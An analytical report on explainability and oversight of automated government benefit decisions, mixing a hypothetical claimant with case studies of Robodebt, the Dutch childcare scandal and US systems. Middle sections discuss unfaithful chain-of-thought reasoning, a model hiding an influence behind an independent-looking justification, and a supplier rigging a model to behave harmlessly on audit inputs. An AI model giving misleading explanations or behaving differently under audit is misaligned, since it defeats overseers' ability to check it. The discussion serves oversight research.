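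If an agency decides 100,000 claims a year, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more wrong decisions a year. But the agency can correct a rule it can read. Suppose again that the agents wrongly decide half of the 4,000 claims involving illnesses that come and go. If someone reading a table noticed and changed the rule behind 1,000 of those 2,000 mistakes, the correction would make up for the lost percentage point. A fair comparison would therefore count the errors that remain after people have had a chance to inspect each system.

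### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

A local approximation, such as LIME, is a simple formula that imitates an opaque model around one case. The program makes many altered copies of Barker's file, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, usually giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. A small version with only two facts shows the procedure. Suppose the opaque model gives these points:

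| Version of Barker's file | Points |
| --- | --- |
| As it stands | 6 |
| With the note about falls | 8 |
| With a specialist's letter | 9 |
| With both | 9 |

The last version differs most from her real file. If the program gives it almost no weight, the best-fitting formula is 6 points, plus 3 for the letter and 2 for the note. If the program weights all four versions equally, the formula is 6.5 points, plus 2 for the letter and 1 for the note. Under the first formula, the note would have brought Barker to 8 points and won her the claim. Under the second, she would have reached only 7.5 and lost. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because of how the program weights the versions, a setting that the caseworker would probably never see.

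A counterfactual explanation reports the smallest change that would turn the refusal into an award, without presenting the formula. The program searches for that change, and engineers can check it by running the model on the altered file. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that this kind of information can be an appropriate part of an explanation. But someone has to decide which changes count as small and which the program may consider. Here, either the letter or the note would have been enough to change the decision. If the agency always reported the letter, its explanation would be true but would direct attention away from evidence that its own software had lost.

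*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared six post-hoc explanation methods on four real datasets and eight models. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners appeared to have no principled way to choose between them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree more often. This would remove some confusion for caseworkers, but two methods that agree can both omit the factor that mattered.

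A supplier could also deliberately make a local approximation misleading. Many of the altered files combine facts in ways that no real claimant's file would. The supplier could build a model that detects these files and applies a harmless rule to them and a different rule to real claims. An auditor could make this harder by testing with altered files that look real.

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) found that most explanation methods had generic goals, with no clear use or intended user. This makes it harder to choose a method for a particular job.

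### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

In the European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending, professionals who saw a separate grade for each of an applicant's characteristics were no more likely to reject the discriminatory AI's advice than the fair AI's. An explanation can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question after seeing its answer to a similar one. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition they had not mentioned. Some volunteers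 dropped a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that turned out not to matter.

The study was small, used an old model and tested prediction, not whether people would overrule a decision. Still, the pattern would be dangerous in a benefit office, because a caseworker who becomes more confident in a refusal after reading a fluent explanation, but no better at spotting errors, is less likely to check the file.

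Explanations helped more when Hong and Roth asked AI systems to make the same predictions. When GPT-4's first answer was wrong, these systems often predicted that it would give the same answer to the follow-up question. Seeing the explanation made them up to 30 percentage points less likely to do so. An agency therefore shouldn't treat a test that uses software in place of human reviewers as evidence of how its caseworkers will do.

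### What a language model writes and what it computes

A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, running many layers of calculation for each. Models that reason step by step write a "chain of thought" before the answer, and this text feeds into later calculations, so it can affect the result. But the text doesn't record the calculations that produce each word. If Barker's points agent writes "no specialist's letter, so 6 points", the missing letter may have determined the score, or the model may have already arrived at 6 for another reason before writing the sentence.

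Researchers spent several years looking for mismatches between models' explanations and how the models reached their answers. Some planted a cue in a question to push the model towards an answer, then checked whether its explanation mentioned the cue. Others looked for errors in the reasoning. Mayne, Kang and colleagues object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that such failures become rarer as models improve, so these tests reveal less and less about the best ones. In its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic admitted that it had no workable tests dedicated to the faithfulness of the model's reasoning.

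OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company measured this. Astra performs a task, and a second model tries to work out facts about what Astra did, such as whether a planted hint influenced its answer. The second model sees either the chain of thought alone, Astra's actions and final answers alone, or everything.

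The second model usually did worse with Astra than with Sol when it was given only the chain of thought. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap narrowed when the reasoning was longer, but it persisted in two of the tests. One involved health questions and a patient's opinion. The added information shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. When the second model was given only the final answers to these questions, it did better with Astra than with Sol, because Astra's answers more often acknowledged the added information.

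The UK's AI Security Institute tested how much Astra can do without writing any reasoning. It estimated that Astra can solve 30.9-minute competition mathematics problems half the time, compared with 3.6-minute problems for Sol. Astra's figure may be too high if it had seen some of the problems in training. Even so, deciding how many points a missing letter is worth probably takes less calculation than these problems, so a points agent built on such a model could do it without leaving any written account of its reasoning.

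An agency might not see a model's chain of thought. The institute received only summaries of it through the service OpenAI offers customers, and up to 80 per cent of those summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

OpenAI's measurements show whether an observer can detect an influence on a model's behaviour. That could help an auditor discover that the missing letter affected thousands of scores. But it would not give Barker a reason, which would have to connect her illness to the statute and explain why the letter should influence the output.

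Written reasoning may also become less informative. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which run text through the same layers more than once and so do more computation per word that doesn't appear in the written reasoning. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead the development of an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable. A government could require such a standard in its purchasing contracts, but it would need another way to check its systems if suppliers stopped meeting it.

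### Words inside the calculation

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a method intended to read part of a language model's calculation directly. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens identifies a pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later, on average over a thousand sample texts. When applied at a particular moment in the model's work, the lens gives a ranked list of words that the model may never write.

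Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens before the answer, 8. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. This is stronger evidence of how Claude reached its answer than a written explanation, because changing the internal pattern changed the answer.

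The method covers only part of what the model does. The patterns hold a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The lens works mainly with concepts that have a single-word name. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are present but not how the model connects them. The researchers also cannot predict which tasks will use these patterns, and Anthropic does not claim that the lens would reveal every plan a model might carry out. Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the findings on another model.

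Suppose the lens showed "missing", "letter" and "mild" while the points agent read Barker's file. An engineer could replace "mild" with "severe" and see whether the score changed. If it did, she would have good evidence that the agent had treated a missing letter as a sign of mild illness. She would still have to find out how many points Barker lost as a result and whether the rules allow it. She would also need access to the model's internal numbers, and a contractor that rents the model from its developer may not have that access.

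### Accurate accounts of every step can miss the cause

Suppose each of Barker's agents gave a perfectly faithful explanation. The records agent reports that it left out notes by anyone other than a doctor, to keep its summary to two pages. The points agent reports that it awarded 6 points because it found no specialist's letter and no evidence of falls. The letter-writing agent reports that it sent a refusal because 6 is less than 8. None of these explanations shows that the physiotherapist's note would have won Barker her claim. The records agent left the note out without information about how many points it was worth, so the points agent scored the claim with no sign that the note existed.

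If *f* turns the file *x* into a summary and *g* turns the summary into points, the score is *g*(*f*(*x*)). One explanation describes *f* and another describes *g*. To find out how much the note in the file affected the score, someone has to change the note and run both steps again.

The steps can also interact, so a counterfactual explanation that is accurate for one step can be wrong for the whole chain. Barker's refusal letter said that a specialist's letter would have raised her score to 9, which was accurate for the points agent taken alone. Suppose she sends in a long specialist's letter, and the records agent drops the notes about stairs and standing to stay within two pages. If each note was worth 2 points, she gains 3 points and loses 4, so her score falls from 6 to 5.

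Small errors in the explanations also compound, as control loss does in Williamson's formula. An official who predicts each agent's behaviour correctly 90 per cent of the time will be right about a chain of eight agents only about 43 per cent of the time, if her errors are independent and never cancel out.

### Can an official predict how the decision would change?

An explanation that reports the real cause should help someone predict what the system will do in a slightly different case. Mayne and colleagues turned this idea into a test. A model first judges a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Other models then predict how it will judge a second case that differs in one or two facts, both with and without seeing the explanation. The measure is

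gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 85 per cent, the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors, so the gain is 25 per cent. A gain of 100 per cent would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanation misled people more than it helped.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them about health, work or money. A model's explanation of its answer to one case helped five other models predict its answer to the second, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than ones a different model wrote for the same answer, even when the other model was stronger, so they seem to contain some information about how the model decides. But in 5 to 15 per cent of pairs, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

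In one example, researchers asked GPT-5.2 to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The same formula gives a gain of only about 5 per cent for Hong and Roth's volunteers. The volunteers answered different questions about an older model, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, an agency should test its own officials instead of relying on results from software.

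Barker's agency could use pairs of invented files that differ in one fact. In half the pairs, that difference would change the system's decision. Caseworkers would see the first file and its decision, then predict the decision on the second. They would also see the explanation for 200 pairs, but not for another 200. If they were right 60 per cent of the time without explanations and 84 per cent with them, the gain would be 24 of a possible 40 percentage points, or 60 per cent. Each accuracy figure would have a margin of error of about five to seven percentage points.

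The result would depend on where the researchers changed the fact. They should change it in the original documents and run the whole chain, because changing only the summary would not reveal that the physiotherapist's note was missing. They should also count the cases in which an explanation turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. Finally, they should ask the caseworkers how confident they are, because an explanation that raises confidence more than accuracy may be worse than no explanation.

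An official with the six-line table and the extracted facts should be able to predict almost every result, and the agency can judge an opaque system by the same standard. But the table would meet that standard even though it gives three points for a specialist's letter. Officials who can predict what a system will do still have to decide whether the statute allows it.

The agency could require a minimum gain before a system may settle claims, and limit systems that fall short to sorting files for caseworkers. It would need to repeat the test whenever the contractor changed a model, because a more capable model's written reasoning can reveal less, as Astra's does compared with Sol's.

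## Can a government stop a failing system and repair the harm?

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for more than four years, even though officials could work out any of its results with a calculator. Government lawyers had also warned before it began that its method might not comply with the statute.

Three other failures of automated government have a long public record: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Michigan's unemployment fraud system MiDAS, and the formulas that Arkansas and Idaho used to allocate care to disabled people.

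| System | How it worked | Who could follow it | First clear warning | When and how it stopped | Cost of repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | Spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and demanded back any benefit this seemed to rule out | Anyone with a calculator | Late 2014, from government lawyers | November 2019, after advice from the Solicitor-General | About A$1.4 billion in cash, and about A$1 billion in cancelled debts |
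| Dutch childcare benefits | A risk score picked applications to check; officials reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small errors | Officials could follow the repayment rule, but few could follow the score | 2017 at the latest, from a tax office lawyer and the National Ombudsman | October 2019, when the highest administrative court changed its reading of the law | €6.9 billion by the end of 2025 |
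| MiDAS | Looked for mismatches in records and declared fraud without an official | The agency's engineers and contractors | April 2015 at the latest, from a lawsuit | August 2015, when the agency ended automatic fraud findings | About $21 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement |
| Arkansas | Sorted people into levels of care from their answers to a questionnaire | Its designers, but not the nurses who asked the questions | 2016, from people who lost hours of care | May 2018, by order of a state court | Unknown |
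| Idaho | A formula fitted to past spending set each person's care budget | Anyone with the spreadsheet, which the state withheld | 2012, from a lawsuit | March 2016, when a federal court ruled it unconstitutional | Unknown |

Press accounts of these cases often disagree. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, in an essay attacking the Emirates' plan for AI agents, write that in 2021 a self-learning system in the Netherlands wrongly accused about 35,000 families. The Dutch government had recognised 43,753 victims by the end of 2025. The cabinet resigned in 2021, but the demands for money came earlier. "Self-learning" could describe only the risk score, because people made the repayment rule that ruined families. People also wrote the rules that produced the false debts in Robodebt and MiDAS. Analysts estimated the weights in Idaho's formula from data, while Arkansas used fixed sorting rules that researchers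 had derived from earlier data.

### Robodebt and the limits of interpretability

Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, has no work for the other half, and reports both correctly. Her annual income is A$26,000. Robodebt would have averaged that over 26 fortnights, as if she had earned A$1,000 in each.

Now take an invented benefit that pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. She was entitled to A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights without work. On an assumed income of A$1,000 she would have been entitled to only A$50, so the system finds an overpayment of A$450 in each, or A$5,850 in all. In fact she owes nothing. (For someone on steady wages, averaging gives the right answer, so a test on such people would have found no fault.)

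The department then asked the person to prove that she had reported her income correctly. If she could not, perhaps because the payslips were from 2010, it demanded the money. The government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment approving the latest compensation. The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

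It had several chances to avoid or stop this:

- In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, which looked at what people actually earned each fortnight. Policy staff added that the resulting debts might be wrong.
- In February 2015, a briefing told two ministers that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month said that no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging.
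- In January 2017, after heavy public criticism, the Department of Human Services paused the scheme to fix problems in how it ran. In April the Ombudsman found that it complied with the law, and it resumed.
- In September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. The government gave up relying on averaging alone two months later.

Officials interfered with two of these chances. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they were preparing the 2015 proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

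This is the most important finding in the four cases for writing interpretability rules. A rule that agencies may use only systems people can understand would have allowed Robodebt. A test of whether officials can predict a system's results would also have allowed it, because officials could have predicted all of Robodebt's results.

Interpretability helped at first, because the lawyers could compare the method with the statute, and they found the fault before the scheme sent any demands. If a learned model had estimated the overpayments, they might have had no stated rule to compare. But their advice did not bind the officials who wanted the scheme, and Cabinet never saw it. An interpretable system lets someone find an unlawful rule, but that person also needs the power to stop its use or a way to tell someone who has that power.

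### A harsh rule in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax office paid childcare benefit in advance and checked it afterwards. If a parent could not document a small part of her costs, officials often demanded the whole year's benefit back, because they read the statute as all or nothing. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld that reading until October 2019.

From 2013, officials used a risk score to help choose which applications to examine, and one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has since ruled on 31 complaints from parents. It found indirect discrimination on grounds of race in 27 and direct discrimination in one.

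In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax office, wrote in a memo that the office had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it. She is now the state secretary in charge of repairing the damage. In October 2026 she told Dutch radio that she hoped to finish by the end of 2027 and make her post unnecessary (NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*).

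### Michigan, Arkansas and Idaho

MiDAS compared what unemployed people had told the state with what employers reported. When they did not match, it sent the claimant multiple-choice questions, often to an online account she had stopped using. If she did not answer in time, the software could record fraud, and the state could demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the benefit. MiDAS also averaged a claimant's quarterly earnings across the weeks of the quarter, the same mistake Robodebt made over a longer period.

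The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015. About 85 per cent of the roughly 40,000 that the software had made alone were wrong. Officials had taken some part in another 22,600 or so, and 44 per cent of those were wrong, which is still far too high an error rate for accusations of fraud. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference in error rates is not an exact measure of the officials' effect.

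Before 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. Then the state had them ask each person a long list of questions and let an algorithm set the hours. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh report that cuts to care in Arkansas and Idaho ranged from 20 to 50 per cent and affected people with multiple sclerosis. During the litigation it emerged that the software mishandled some conditions, including cerebral palsy, but the state court stopped the system because the agency had not followed the proper procedure for making a rule.

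Idaho's formula was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet, but the state at first treated it as a trade secret. After a court ordered the state to disclose it, experts found that the analysts who built it had thrown out about two-thirds of their records because of gaps and errors.

### Would the proposed safeguards have worked?

| Case | Limit on delegation depth | Interpretable model | Reviewer with power to overrule |
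| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | No, unless the limit was zero | No, the method was already interpretable | Would have cancelled individual debts, but not the scheme |
| Dutch childcare benefits | No, officials made the demands | Might have exposed the use of nationality, but not changed the repayment rule | No, while the courts upheld that rule |
| MiDAS | No, unless the limit was zero | No, people had written its rules | Would have prevented some false findings |
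| Arkansas | No, unless the limit was zero | Unclear | Would probably have prevented the most obvious errors |
| Idaho | No, unless the limit was zero | No, the formula was simple but secret | Would probably have prevented the most obvious errors |

These delegation chains were short. In Robodebt, executives chose the method and software applied it, a delegation depth of one. A cap of three would have allowed Robodebt and the three American systems. A limit of zero would require a person to judge every case, so whether it would have helped depends on the entry in the last column.

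Members of the Australian tribunal that hears welfare appeals could interpret the statute for themselves and overturn debts, and they repeatedly rejected the income averaging used in Robodebt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme stayed in place despite these rulings. Each ruling cancelled a debt only for the person who had appealed, so the department could keep sending everyone else demands calculated the same way.

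The Dutch repair figures do not separate families the risk score flagged from those officials investigated for other reasons, so nobody can say how many families a better score would have spared. In Arkansas, an interpretable system might have let nurses spot the coding mistakes in the first weeks. But many of the cuts followed from the rules themselves, and nurses would have had no authority to change the hours even if they had seen this.

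### What repair costs

The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts total redress at about A$2.4 billion, including debts the government cancelled before anyone had paid them. The cash cost is up to about A$1.41 billion, made up of refunds of the A$751 million the government had collected, A$112 million from a first settlement in 2021, and up to A$548.5 million from the second. In 2015 the government had expected the package of welfare measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

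The new settlement provides A$475 million in compensation. A person who repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without proving loss, or ask for an individual assessment, which can pay up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Relatives can also claim if they became mentally ill after a death that a debt contributed to. Services Australia expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

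*Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reports that about 125,000 people registered in time. That is fewer than three in ten of those who received an unlawful demand, and the rest will get nothing from this settlement. The 2021 settlement did not require people to register. One objector to the new terms wrote that poor and vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register.

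Repair has been much harder in the Netherlands. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), which contains government answers to the lower house of parliament, puts the cost to the end of 2025 at about €6.9 billion. That is roughly €158,000 for each recognised victim, compared with about A$3,300 for each person who received a Robodebt demand. Comparing the two figures does not show which repair effort was more efficient, because Dutch families lost far larger sums and some lost jobs and homes. Only about €1.7 billion of the Dutch money went on the two main compensation payments to parents. The rest includes schemes for children, former partners and debts, and the cost of running the operation. The total budget is approaching €12 billion.

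The difference comes partly from the kind of mistake each government made. Every debt based only on averaging was unlawful, so Australia could search its records for these debts and cancel them all together. Interpretability made the victims easy to identify, although it did not prevent the harm. In the Netherlands, officials had to open each file and decide whether the tax office had treated that family unfairly. About 69,000 people applied. A quick first test missed 14,805 parents whom a full assessment later accepted, a third of all recognised victims.

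The full assessments are now finished, and compensation averaged about €40,400, with a minimum of €30,000. Parents who lost more can claim further damages, but the committee that first handled those claims was so slow that the 9,000 parents in its queue faced waiting another 15 years (Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026)). The government has offered them two faster routes, and four in five applicants choose the one where they tell their story to a foundation. According to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, the foundation settles about 300 claims a month and would need to settle at least 675 to meet the target for the end of 2027.

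The operation may also have paid the wrong people. Waarmaarraar's *Hoofdprijs*, a blog post relaying reporting by the newspaper NRC, describes a family that received about €690,000. A court later found that the tax office had not treated the family unfairly. The office's log of outgoing letters showed that it had repeatedly asked the mother for evidence. For years the repair operation had assumed that parents like her received no warning, and auditors confirmed only in 2025 that the log was reliable. NRC believes thousands of payments may have been based on the same assumption. The family's lawyer disputes the court's reasoning and expects to appeal.

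### Prosecutions and law reform

None of the six people whom Australia's Royal Commission referred to the anti-corruption body faces prosecution as a result. The body cleared four of corrupt conduct, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was the minister responsible in 2015. It did not refer the other two, Withnell and Wilson, to prosecutors because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The body's own findings required proof only on the balance of probabilities. In the Netherlands, prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax office.

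The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, including one to create a body with the power to monitor automated decisions (The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*). Australia has carried out the changes to how departments prepare budget proposals and answer the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption body thought these changes should be enough to prevent the same kind of deception, but they would not detect a faulty system whose managers were honest. Michigan's legislature reduced the state's penalties for unemployment fraud in 2017.

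The Dutch cabinet sent parliament a bill in October 2026 that clarifies the steps and deadlines of the repair operation and applies the same terms to parents who now live abroad (Enneking (2026), in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). The cabinet also plans to replace childcare benefit with direct payments to childcare providers, so that parents would no longer risk having to pay it back. Reform of the other benefits is less advanced. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026) counts 576,000 large repayment demands across the benefit system in 2024.

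Repairing the harm could still become more expensive. In December 2026, three Dutch MPs asked the government about a Hague court ruling that, by their account, holds the state liable for harm to the children of a parent affected by the scandal (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

### Staff who can still do the work

Suppose Joan Barker's minister learns that the agents get 2,800 of 100,000 claims wrong each year, and considers switching them off. If the agency still had 200 caseworkers, each deciding 500 claims a year, they could take over the whole caseload. With only 20, they could decide 10,000 claims a year, so switching off the agents would prevent about 230 wrong decisions each month but leave 7,500 people without a decision. A conscientious minister might well leave them on. She still has the legal power to stop the system, but the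 staff cuts have made it too harmful to use.

She could suspend part of the system. Most of the mistakes fall among the 4,000 claims involving illnesses that come and go, and eight caseworkers could decide those by hand. An agency therefore doesn't need enough staff to decide every claim by hand if the software can separate out the affected claims and the caseworkers have kept up their skills. The agency could check this by having staff decide a few hundred claims a year without the agents and recording how long they take.

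Stopping a system without a replacement can leave a government without intensive checks for years. The Dutch benefits office halted such checks in 2020 because of the scandal and began to restart them, in phases, only in 2025. The government cannot say how much it loses to fraud and error. Repair also takes staff: at the end of 2025, the repair organisation employed the equivalent of 1,889 full-time workers, slightly more than the 1,840 at the office that runs the benefits.

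There is little direct evidence on how staff cuts affect a government's ability to withdraw a system. According to press accounts, Michigan's unemployment agency shed several hundred workers around the time it introduced MiDAS. But the agency ended automatic fraud findings within months of the first major lawsuit, faster than Australia did with Robodebt. In the commentary *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* (The Regulatory Review), the law professor Michael Karanicolas plausibly argues that agencies will struggle to assess AI tools after mass layoffs have removed the people who understood the work, but he presents no measurements.

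### Authority to stop, and a condition for restarting

The 2017 pause shows that Human Services had the authority to stop Robodebt. It used the pause to improve letters and procedures but kept averaging income. Before the scheme resumed, officials had to show that the method was lawful only to the Ombudsman, whom a senior official was misleading. The Solicitor-General's advice ended the scheme within about two months in 2019, and the government could have asked for that advice in 2017 or 2014.

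A power to suspend a system should therefore come with conditions for restarting it. Barker's agency could require a published legal opinion from outside the department and a new sample of decisions that caseworkers have reviewed using the full file. The opinion would have caught Robodebt's legal fault and the sample would have caught its false debts, even if officials had kept withholding the 2014 advice.

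The contract can make suspension needlessly expensive. If Barker's agency has promised its contractor £20 a claim for at least 100,000 claims a year, a six-month suspension costs £1 million for work that nobody does, on top of the caseworkers' pay. An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs, when it could insist on the right to suspend without paying for claims the contractor doesn't process, a copy of all records in a form it can read, and the contractor's help in moving the work back to staff. Idaho's secrecy is a reason to add a right to show the method to a court and to independent experts.

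Agencies also need a plan for retiring a system. Karanicolas warns that if a court finds an AI tool unreliable, this could cast doubt on years of earlier decisions that relied on it. To reopen those decisions, the agency must know which version of the tool was used in each case. Australia could identify the debts it had calculated by averaging income because it had used one method and kept a record of each demand. Barker's agency could find the other claims with missing notes only if it had kept the agents' summaries.

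### Appeals that change more than one case

Many people never reached the person who could have helped them. In Michigan, some claimants missed the appeal deadline because the notice was in an online account they no longer opened. In Australia, people had to know that averaging could be challenged before they could challenge it. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services from 2016, abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

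Winning in court may not be enough either. By the end of 2025, Dutch judges had ordered the repair organisation 17,937 times to decide a parent's case by a set date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines (79 per cent). In June 2026, after a ruling by the Council of State, an MP pressed Palmen to say how she would restore the legal protection that parliament had meant parents to have (Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur* (2026)).

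An agency could treat successful appeals as a warning about the whole system. If a tribunal overturned ten of Barker's agency's refusals in three months for the same reason, a rule could stop the agents from refusing anyone else on that ground until the agency appealed to a higher court or changed its practice. Such a rule would have forced a decision on Robodebt while the tribunal was still rejecting the use of income averaging one case at a time. The threshold would have to be set carefully, because a few similar mistakes are bound to occur by chance in 100,000 claims a year.

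### Failures that never surfaced

These cases are public because they ended in lawsuits, inquiries or both, so they are a poor sample of failures. Someone who gets a letter demanding money they don't owe has a reason to find a lawyer. A wrongful refusal is easier to miss, because a person like Barker may believe that she does not qualify. The public record therefore probably underrepresents wrongful refusals compared with wrongful demands. A capable administration may also keep some failures secret.

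The sample is also biased against the safeguards, because it omits the harm they prevented. If lawyers in another department had read a proposed formula, found it unlawful and persuaded their minister to drop it, there would probably have been no scandal or royal commission to record it. Robodebt shows that an interpretable system can do great harm, but we cannot tell from these four cases how often interpretability has prevented such harm.

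Governments have withdrawn some failing systems early. After school exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used a formula to set grades for 18-year-olds. The formula lowered about two in five of the grades teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned it four days after the results came out. Every student got their results on the same morning, so the pattern of lowered grades was obvious at once. The government also still had the teachers' grades to use instead.

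Amsterdam stopped its system even earlier. The city built an interpretable model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for closer review. An early version was biased against applicants with a migrant background, so the developers corrected it and tested it on real applications in 2023. New biases appeared, and the model did no better than the existing process. The city dropped the model, and caseworkers, who had kept doing the job throughout, carried on. The details are public largely because Amsterdam let journalists examine the project.
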